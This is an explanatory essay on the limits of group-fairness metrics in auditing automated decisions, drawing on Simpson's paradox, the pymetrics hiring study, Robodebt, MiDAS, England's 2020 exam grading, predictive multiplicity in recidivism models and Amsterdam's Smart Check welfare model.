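Combining decisions from different places can create a gap, hide one or reverse its direction. Statisticians call the reversal Simpson's paradox. In *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, Foulds and Pan describe a well-known case from the University of California, Berkeley. In autumn 1973, its graduate programmes admitted men at a higher rate than women overall, but more than half of the departments admitted women at a higher rate. Women had applied more often to selective departments, which lowered their overall admission rate.

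| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Less selective department | 480 of 800 (60%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| More selective department | 40 of 200 (20%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| Both departments | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |

The overall impact ratio for women is 0.63, although women do better than men in each department. Foulds and Pan warn that forcing the overall rates to match could introduce a new bias. However, the department figures do not show whether it is fair for the university to offer so few places in the subjects that women prefer.

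Pooling can also hide discrimination. Suppose a software vendor screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.13 |

Hiring for each job fails the four-fifths rule, but an auditor who pools the decisions will find that group B has the higher selection rate, because most of its members applied for the job that was easier to get.

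### The pymetrics study

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that pooling decisions hid disparities at the vendor pymetrics. They obtained records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Their agreement with pymetrics did not let the company veto the findings. Harver now owns pymetrics (General, 2026, *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*).

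Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of people chosen at random from its database. It recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and 58% do at an average position. Employers probably reject most of the others without looking at their applications, since the average position attracts 2,404 applicants. The company also tries to remove group disparities from each model.

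| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested separately | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

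The pooled impact ratios are all well above 0.8, in line with an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers. But Bommasani and colleagues assessed each job separately, following the US guidelines in force during those years. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

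Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. The correction reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 (17.6%) to 82.

Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants. If pymetrics had recommended people at the rate of the most-selected group at each affected position, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Pooling positions by occupation also hid most of these disparities. The average impact ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

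The disparities looked larger when Bommasani and colleagues combined race with sex. Among applications from Black women, 43.8% went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. The corresponding figure was 35.4% for Black men and 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase may be arithmetic, because an impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, and splitting groups into smaller ones tends to raise the highest rate.

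The study leaves open whether the affected applicants were wronged. Bommasani and colleagues could not measure how well applicants would have done the jobs, or how well the models predicted this. They also did not know whom the employers hired, or whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with smaller disparities. They applied a US standard to applicants from around the world, of whom only 16% gave the United States as their country and 54% gave no country. The results might also differ for a vendor that screens résumés instead of using games.

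Race was missing for 59.8% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect their count of affected people to be too low, because it excludes applicants who did not state their race and positions where too few applicants did. The missing answers could also distort the impact ratios in either direction if people who state their race fare differently from those who do not.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position. New York City's Local Law 144 provides for bias audits of hiring software, but the city's example calculation appears to pool data from different positions and even different employers.

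### People whom every employer rejects

Separate ratios for each position still don't show what happens to a person who applies for several. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups all apply to the same two employers, and each employer rejects 50 people from each group.

| In each group | Rejected by employer 1 | Rejected by employer 2 | Rejected by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers reject the same people | 50 | 50 | 50 |
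| Employers decide independently | 50 | 50 | about 25 |
| Employers reject different people | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Every impact ratio is 1.0 in all three cases because each ratio uses only one employer's totals. Comparing how often members of each group are rejected by both employers would also show no difference. An auditor would have to track individuals across employers to see that half of each group has no chance anywhere.

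Researchers worry about this because many employers use the same or similar software, a situation called algorithmic monoculture. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each application had been rejected independently at the average rate of 41.8%, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using the actual selection rates at the positions people applied to, and again found more people with no recommendation than expected by chance. However, only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 20 people, and 84% of all applicants applied just once.

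In some cases, two employers used the same model, so an applicant who failed at one was certain to fail at the other. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models used by more than one employer, but few applicants applied to different employers that used the same model. More often, different models evaluated the same game results, because pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Applicants in that experiment were rejected everywhere about as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of such rejections at pymetrics may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor. But Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing,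 whereas real applicants differ in ability. Weak candidates would often fail everywhere even if each employer used its own accurate test. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. Applying to every job is unrealistic, so the researchers then limited each person's options to models that shared other applicants with the models that person had faced. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

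*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) reports Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that excluding the same people everywhere is unfair even if the algorithms are accurate overall. The paper adds an argument from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin about bottlenecks, which are decisions that control access to many opportunities. It describes an imaginary society in which being a warrior is the only desirable career and a single test selects the warriors. Even if every child had the same training, those with other talents would have no way to succeed, and any flaw in the test would affect everyone.

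Jain and colleagues therefore want a variety of selection methods, some of which use different information or reward different qualities. Bommasani and colleagues propose more immediate steps, such as having government agencies monitor how many employers depend on the same vendors and look for people whom the whole market excludes. Agencies cannot find these people in the workforce statistics that US employers have reported to the EEOC, because those statistics do not link one person's applications to different companies. Vendors' records can show who they are, and Bommasani and colleagues ask legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

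### When group data are missing

Many auditors do not know which group each person belongs to. Bommasani and colleagues used only applicants who had stated their race, and had no names from which to guess the rest. Auditors who have names and addresses often estimate the missing information. A common method starts with how often people with a given surname belong to each group, then adjusts for where the person lives:

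P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 60% to group A. An applicant with this surname lives in an area that is home to 3% of all members of group B and 1% of all members of group A. Multiplying each group's surname share by its area share gives 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for group B and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for group A, so the applicant has a two-thirds chance of belonging to group B. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where people live. The auditor can then put the applicant in group B or count the applicant as two thirds of a member.

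When an auditor guesses which group each person belongs to, wrong guesses can hide a disparity. Suppose a company selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67. The groups are equally large, and the auditor assigns a random quarter of each group to the other. The measured rates are then 55% and 45%, and the ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule.

An auditor's mistakes about who belongs to which group may not be random. Members of group B who live among group A may be richer or better educated than other members of group B, and so more likely to be selected. If the auditor mistakes them for members of group A, the disparity can look larger than it is.

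Auditors can calculate the range of results that fit the data without making assumptions about these mistakes. Suppose they know how many members of each group live in each of two areas and how many people the company selected from each area.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of group A | 100 | 900 |
| Members of group B | 900 | 100 |
| People selected | 400 | 600 |

Treating everyone in area 1 as group B and everyone in area 2 as group A gives an impact ratio of 40 / 60 = 0.67. But the company may have selected all 100 members of group A in area 1 and nobody from group B in area 2. It would then have selected 300 of the 1,000 members of group B and 700 of the 1,000 members of group A, a ratio of 0.43. At the other extreme, it may have selected nobody from group A in area 1 and all 100 members of group B in area 2. It would then have selected 500 people from each group, a ratio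 of 1.0.

The auditor guesses people's group correctly 90% of the time, but the data are consistent with both a severe disparity and perfect parity. Asking a random sample of applicants in each area which group they belong to would narrow the range of possible disparities.

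## Harms that fall on all groups alike

Even an auditor who knows everyone's group can miss a harm that all the groups share. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly accuses 5% of honest men and 5% of honest women of fraud. The ratio between the two error rates is 1.0 and the difference is zero. If the agency wrongly accused half of the honest men and half of the honest women, neither figure would change, but the agency would have wronged ten times as many people.

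In three well-documented cases, in Australia, Michigan and England, people objected to an automated public system mainly because of how it treated everyone it assessed, rather than because of a gap between protected groups. The harm was still uneven in at least two of these cases.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator, APRA, reports that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging" and continued until November 2019 despite heavy public criticism since 2016.

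Averaging was simple arithmetic and involved no machine learning. The department spread a person's annual income evenly across the tax year, then compared the average with what the person had reported while on benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, told ANU Reporter that he had warned about this in 2017 and had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

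Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in a full-time job from July to December, then studies from January to June and correctly reports no income while on benefits. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so averaging spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The student appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight for six months, and the department demands repayment of benefits that the student was entitled to.

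The method gives the right answer only for people with steady incomes. Whiteford wrote in The Conversation that a steady income was an unlikely assumption for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students. The errors therefore fell unevenly even among people on benefits.

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, and collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that averaging had produced inaccurate results. Its final report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide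 after receiving debt notices.

These totals do not separate people by sex, race or disability. A comparison by age would probably have shown a gap, because students were especially exposed to the error. A comparison of men and women might have shown none. Closing an age gap would not have made any of the debts lawful, and the department could have closed it by sending more false demands to older people. According to an analysis in The Conversation, community activists, journalists, politicians and legal aid won a remedy for the victims.

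### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) says the false accusations occurred between October 2013 and August 2015. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17 (2016), a local television station that investigated the system for a year.

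A state review found that 93% of the computer system's fraud findings were wrong (Associated Press, 2017), which means its precision was 7%. The state later reviewed about 28,000 more fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. By May 2017, it had reversed about 47.5% of those it had examined that year (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The two rates describe different sets of cases, so the lower one does not correct the higher one.

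These published error rates cover all claimants together. Splitting the 93% figure by group would have revealed little, because when the overall rate is so close to 100%, the groups' rates can't differ much. If half of the accused were men and half were women, the most unequal split possible would be 100% for one sex and 86% for the other. Even that ratio, 0.86, would pass a four-fifths threshold.

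Comparing the share of honest claimants accused in each group could have revealed a disparity. For example, MiDAS might have accused 10% of honest women and 2% of honest men, even if 93% of its accusations were wrong for both groups. An auditor would need to know the number of honest claimants in each group to check this. But a state that learns that 93% of its fraud findings are false has enough reason to stop making them, whether or not there is a disparity.

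### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the UK government cancelled that summer's exams in England, including A levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use for admissions. It directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to award grades another way and keep them in line with earlier years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* describes the method. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students within each grade. A statistical model then predicted how many students at each school would get each grade in each subject, based on the school's past results and how the 2020 students had done in earlier exams.

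Suppose the model predicted two As, six Bs and twelve Cs for a school's 20 history students. The two students their teachers ranked highest would get As, the next six would get Bs and the rest would get Cs, whatever grades the teachers had proposed. Ofqual did this because the teachers' proposed grades were generous and would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%.

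The model lowered 39% of A-level grades and raised about 2%. Noden, Rutherford and colleagues found in *Grading gaps in summer 2020* that 10.3% of candidates lost a total of three or more grades across their subjects.

This system had by far the most thorough group analysis of the three. Ofqual compared results by gender, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs, eligibility for free school meals and socioeconomic status. It checked whether the gaps between groups had grown since 2018 and 2019, and found no evidence of bias. In the 30 subjects it analysed, the share of Black students' entries graded A or A* rose from 16.4% in 2019 to 17.7%, while the share for white students rose from 24.7% to 25.5%. These grades would have failed a four-fifths test, since 17.7 / 25.5 = 0.69, but so would the ordinary exam results of 2019, with a ratio of 0.66. Ofqual used the earlier gaps as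 its baseline, so its analysis could not show whether those gaps were just.

Critics asked instead whose grades the model had lowered. Ofqual's *Annex Q* gives figures for students from areas of low and high socioeconomic status.

| | Low status | High status |
|---|---|---|
| A or above, teachers' grades | 31.4% | 39.7% |
| A or above, model's grades | 21.0% | 28.3% |
| Drop in percentage points | 10.4 | 11.4 |
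| Drop as a share of teachers' grades | 33% | 29% |
| C or above, teachers' grades | 85.0% | 89.3% |
| C or above, model's grades | 74.6% | 81.0% |
| Drop in percentage points | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| Drop as a share of teachers' grades | 12% | 9% |

At grade A, richer students lost more in percentage points, but poorer students lost a larger share of the grades their teachers had proposed. At grade C, poorer students lost more on both measures. Ofqual cautioned that a larger correction for disadvantaged students might be accurate, because research had found that teachers were more likely to overestimate their grades.

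Noden and colleagues looked at which candidates lost at least three grades. After they accounted for school and subject, being female and being Asian each raised the predicted chance of such a loss by little more than one percentage point. They found no evidence of a difference by socioeconomic background, special educational needs or home language.

The type of school mattered more. The model could not make reliable predictions for small classes, so students in classes of fewer than five kept their teachers' generous grades, and those in classes of five to 15 got a blend of those grades and the model's. Small classes are common in independent schools. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, by 2.0 at comprehensives and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. In a statement to Parliament, Ofqual (2020) said that it had known about the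 problem but could not solve it, and that the model still gave independent schools less of an advantage than teachers' grades alone would have. The analysis by ethnicity and socioeconomic status was ill-suited to detecting the effect, because that information was missing for more than 40% of candidates at independent schools and at sixth-form colleges.

Students received the model's grades on 13 August. Four days later, Ofqual replaced each with the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. In *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, Lee, Stringer and Zanini later found that the withdrawn grades did slightly better than their replacements on Ofqual's measure of group fairness, which was how closely grades preserved the usual patterns between groups.

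In the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, explained the failure with an example. Suppose 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. All of them can reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students, but in a normal year about 200 would slip up on the day and get a B. A model that keeps the national results steady has to give 200 of them a B although none has slipped up. The objection, which applies equally to every group, is that nobody can know which students would have slipped up, and the students had no chance to show what they could do.

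Students discovered the problem when they opened their results. In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation found that regulators had checked the grades mostly in aggregate, with limited human review of individual results before release. It considered the resulting complaints predictable. It also concluded that a key cause of the anger was the belief that the model had disadvantaged poorer students, although the regulators' analyses had found that the gaps did not widen.

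### When equally accurate models disagree

Ofqual tested 11 or 12 versions of its model before choosing one. Another version might have given a student near a grade boundary a different grade. Predictive multiplicity occurs when models of similar accuracy make different predictions about the same person. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, explains that what matters is whether an equally valid model could have given another answer, even if the answer given is correct. The difference may come only from the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training.

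Group-fairness metrics do not show whether two models misclassify the same people. Suppose each model misclassifies 100 of the 1,000 people in group A and 100 of the 1,000 in group B, and both models have the same split between false positives and false negatives in each group. Every metric computed from the confusion matrix is then identical for the two models. But they may misclassify the same 200 people and agree about everyone, or misclassify entirely different people and disagree about 400.

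Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often predictions differed between similar models. They used data from prisons in Catalonia, where staff have used software called RisCanvi since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups in the training data, then applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people. But all 78 gave the same prediction for only about 70%, so the classification of more than 550 people depended on the choice of model.

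The models could have disagreed much more. If *r* out of *K* models are wrong about a person, *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person. Suppose ten models each have an error rate of 30%, and the errors are spread so evenly that exactly three models are wrong about each person. Then 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 pairs disagree about each person, and average agreement is 53%. Singh and Castillo proved that spreading the errors evenly always gives the lowest possible agreement. Their models agreed more because they tended to be wrong about the same people, and the disagreements were concentrated among people close to the cut-off.

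Earlier studies, including some on COMPAS data, often found substantial disagreement between models. Singh and Castillo suggest that they found less partly because they required every model to have small gaps between groups and never to raise someone's risk score for progress in rehabilitation. However, *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites work by Long and colleagues showing that imposing group-fairness metrics can make individual predictions more arbitrary.

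Disagreement between models also may not change what happens to a person if a human makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that there has been little evidence on this. The Catalan figures are for predicted labels, and prison staff and judges also consider other information.

### When arbitrariness is wrong

Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision does not always wrong the person it affects. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), they distinguish several meanings of "arbitrary", including unpredictable, unconstrained by rules and unsupported by good reasons. An algorithm that has learned an accidental pattern in its training data is arbitrary only in the last sense, because it follows a rule and will reject the same person every time.

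Creel and Hellman start with a single employer that rejects someone for a silly reason. This need not be a moral wrong, because the applicant had no claim to that particular job and can apply elsewhere. But if the same algorithm, or very similar ones, make the decisions across a whole field such as hiring or lending, an accidental pattern can shut a person out of a large share of the available opportunities. Excluding someone so widely needs a justification, and a quirk of the training data is not one, even if the algorithm satisfies the usual fairness metrics. Creel and Hellman therefore look for ways to make the decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness.

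One objection is that a single arbitrary decision can be serious enough to be wrong by itself. A prisoner who loses parole because of a random seed cannot apply to another prison system. The argument about a single employer also depends on the employer owing the applicant nothing. A government may not demand money from citizens without a legal basis, so Robodebt and MiDAS would have been wrong even if they had pursued only a few people.

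The 2020 grades fit Creel and Hellman's argument better. One model graded nearly every student in the country, and every university a student applied to received the same grade. An exceptional student at a school with few top marks in recent years could therefore lose an A in every application. Ofqual estimated that this problem affected about 0.2% of grades, but said it could not tell in advance which ones to change.

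### Error limits, notice and appeal

Group-fairness metrics are meant to detect discrimination, so their defenders can reply that missing a harm shared by all groups, such as one caused by carelessness or illegality, is not a defect. They would say the right safeguards against such harms are a limit on the absolute error rate, proper notice to the people affected and a right of appeal. However, the three cases expose weaknesses in each of these safeguards.

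A limit on errors would have stopped MiDAS as soon as anyone checked a sample of its findings. Whether it would have stopped Robodebt depends on what officials checked the debts against. They had calculated the debts from averaged income, so a check against averaged income would have found no errors. The errors appear only in a comparison with what people earned each fortnight. This is the problem of the biased target again, and it undermines an absolute measure as easily as a comparison between groups.

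The exam model might well have passed an accuracy test. On 2019 data, its predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, and Ofqual told the committee that this was similar to the consistency of ordinary marking. Nobody could calculate an error rate for 2020, because there were no exam results to compare the grades with.

People cannot contest an accusation they do not know about or understand. Michigan's auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify people properly, so they could not appeal in time. Among those who did appeal, the state upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of cases. That figure should have prompted the wider review that later found 93% of the computer's findings to be wrong, although it would not prove on its own that the system was failing, since innocent people are more likely to appeal.

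An appeal can cancel one person's debt without changing the method that produced it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals rejected the Robodebt scheme's income averaging in numerous individual cases, but the government kept using it until 2019. To protect everyone else, somebody has to collect the decisions, notice the pattern and have the power to halt the system.

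Taylor told the committee that English students who disputed a teacher's judgement had no exam paper or other independent evidence to settle the matter. Ofqual had expected appeals to correct the anomalies and autumn exams to give disappointed students another chance. But schools stayed closed longer than expected, and universities made no arrangements to admit students late.

Appeals are also a poor remedy for predictive multiplicity. A prisoner rated high-risk by 40 models and low-risk by 38 cannot show that the prediction is a mistake, and would not normally know that the other models exist. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, which they compare to an automatic successful appeal. In their test, this reduced the false positive rate to 28%, from 43% for models trained without a fairness objective. It also raised the false negative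 rate from 17% to 31%, so the prison system would miss more people who go on to reoffend.

Ofqual did something similar when it gave every student the higher of two grades. This approach is harder to defend for university places than for punishments, because places are limited and a better grade for one student could deprive another of one. Ofqual acknowledged that the episode had disrupted admissions.

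## What happens when a system is adjusted to reach parity

Developers who find a gap between groups can change the training data, the training method or the model's decisions until the gap closes. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) argues that this is risky because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In one example, a model chooses who gets preventive treatment for a deadly disease. Suppose 10% of group A and 20% of group B would develop the disease, because group B has less access to nutritious food. A hospital that enforces statistical parity might treat 15% of each group. At least 5 of every 100 people in group B would then go without treatment they need, and at least 5 of every 100 in group A would suffer severe side effects from treatment they don't need.

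### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen applications for welfare benefits. Caseworkers had been passing suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations, increase the share that were justified, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

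The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data. Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations that staff had labelled as worthwhile or not. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. The model gave each application a risk score and sent applications that scored above 0.56 to investigators.

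Lighthouse Reports compared the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four metrics.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group (selection rate) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

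Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the metrics and better on the false discovery rate, which is 1 minus precision. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its impact on vulnerable groups.

A group's false positive share equals its false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that needs no investigation. By the table's figures, 53% of Dutch applicants (13.7 / 25.9) and 40% of non-Dutch applicants (17.7 / 43.9) needed no investigation. If the city had equalised the false positive share in these data, the false positive rate would still have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, so an honest non-Dutch applicant would have remained more likely to face investigation than an honest Dutch one.

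The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do. Unlike the model, they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

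To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to people with a Western nationality whose cases had deserved investigation, and to people with a non-Western nationality whose cases had not. It gave less weight to everyone else. This weakened the link in the training data between a non-Western nationality and a need for investigation.

The correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, the metric the city had chosen, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children, which the city had not examined. The impossibility theorems show that certain criteria cannot be met together, but they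 do not imply that narrowing one gap always widens another. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It led to more investigations than before, and a flagged application was hardly more likely to deserve one. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". He and others wanted about 12 more months of testing. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

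Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though it had found them biased against the same two groups as the model in the pilot. The city's public description of the model, *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, lists Smart Check as out of use. But the version last updated in September 2025 still includes the claim, made before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

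### Why the gaps reversed

In the pilot, the gaps changed direction, but the cause is uncertain. One possible cause is the cut-off. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such cases will tend to overestimate how many new applications need checking. Wrong flags became much more common relative to missed cases in the pilot, and Lighthouse Reports concludes from this that the cut-off was too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, but Lighthouse Reports considers the reversal of the gaps harder to explain.

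The applicants may also have changed. The city had closed the gap among people who applied in 2021 and early 2022, but that did not guarantee it would stay closed among those who applied in 2023. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of loan applicants, whose profile can shift with the economy or with changes in who decides to apply. A developer therefore has to keep checking for gaps after a correction. Because staff decided which flags were wrong, a change in their standards could also have changed the gap, even if the model and the applicants had stayed the same.

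Chance could also explain the gap. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men (10%) and 98 women (about 12%), a relative gap of 22%. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in six. If the model instead wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the relative gap would be about the same, but chance would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in thirty. We therefore can't tell from the 22% figure alone whether the model had become biased against women.

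The outside analysis has limits. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the tests itself and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. However, the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the corrected model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings agreed.

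The totals covered one trait at a time, such as gender or citizenship, so they cannot show whether the model treated migrant women unfairly. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart had raised the risk of such treatment with the city before the pilot. It is also unclear how the model compared with caseworkers on the same applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside it.

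### Levelling down

Amsterdam tried to reduce wrongful investigations for one group, but a developer can also reach parity by making a system worse for the group it serves better. Suppose a screening model detects 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. If the developer lowers the detection rate in group A to 70%, the model satisfies equal opportunity, but it misses 20 more of every 100 cancers in group A, and cancer patients in group B are no better off.

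Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* and trace it to how developers choose models. Equal opportunity requires equal detection rates but does not specify how high they should be, so developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement. They lose the least accuracy by changing the decisions the model is least confident about, in whichever group those occur.

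To see how that can favour levelling down, suppose each group includes 100 people with cancer and the model flags everyone whose risk is at least 50%. In group A, the model flags 32 people at 62.5% risk, 20 of whom have cancer. In group B, it does not flag 25 people at 40% risk or 50 people at 20% risk, and each of these sets includes 10 people with cancer. The developer can equalise the detection rates in three ways.

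| | Detection rate in both groups | Change in missed cancers | Change in false alarms | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop flagging the 32 people in group A | 70% | +20 | −12 | +8 |
| Stop flagging 16 of them and flag the 25 people in group B | 80% | 0 | +9 | +9 |
| Flag all 75 people in group B | 90% | −20 | +55 | +35 |

Levelling down adds the fewest errors, so a developer who cares only about accuracy will choose it. But accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary scan. The last option finds 40 more cancers than the first but causes 67 more false alarms, a trade-off many doctors would accept.

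Sometimes the most accurate way to reach parity is to raise one group's rate and lower the other's. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard income and credit datasets, parity came partly from gains for the disadvantaged group and partly from losses for the other. They also cite a review by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, which found that most of the computer vision fairness methods it covered narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group. Reports often leave out such losses because they give only the difference between groups.

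Levelling down also happens without software. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld the closure. Black residents gained no access to a pool, and the closure showed that the city preferred having no public pools to letting Black and white residents share them.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. If a college spends heavily on men's sports and cannot afford to do the same for women, equality may require cutting the men's budget. Benton County, Oregon, also levelled down when it suspended all marriage licences during a dispute over same-sex marriage, as a temporary step towards extending marriage to everyone. A strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake, could defend levelling down more widely. These defences apply poorly to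 cancer screening, since missing a cancer in one patient does not help to find one in another.

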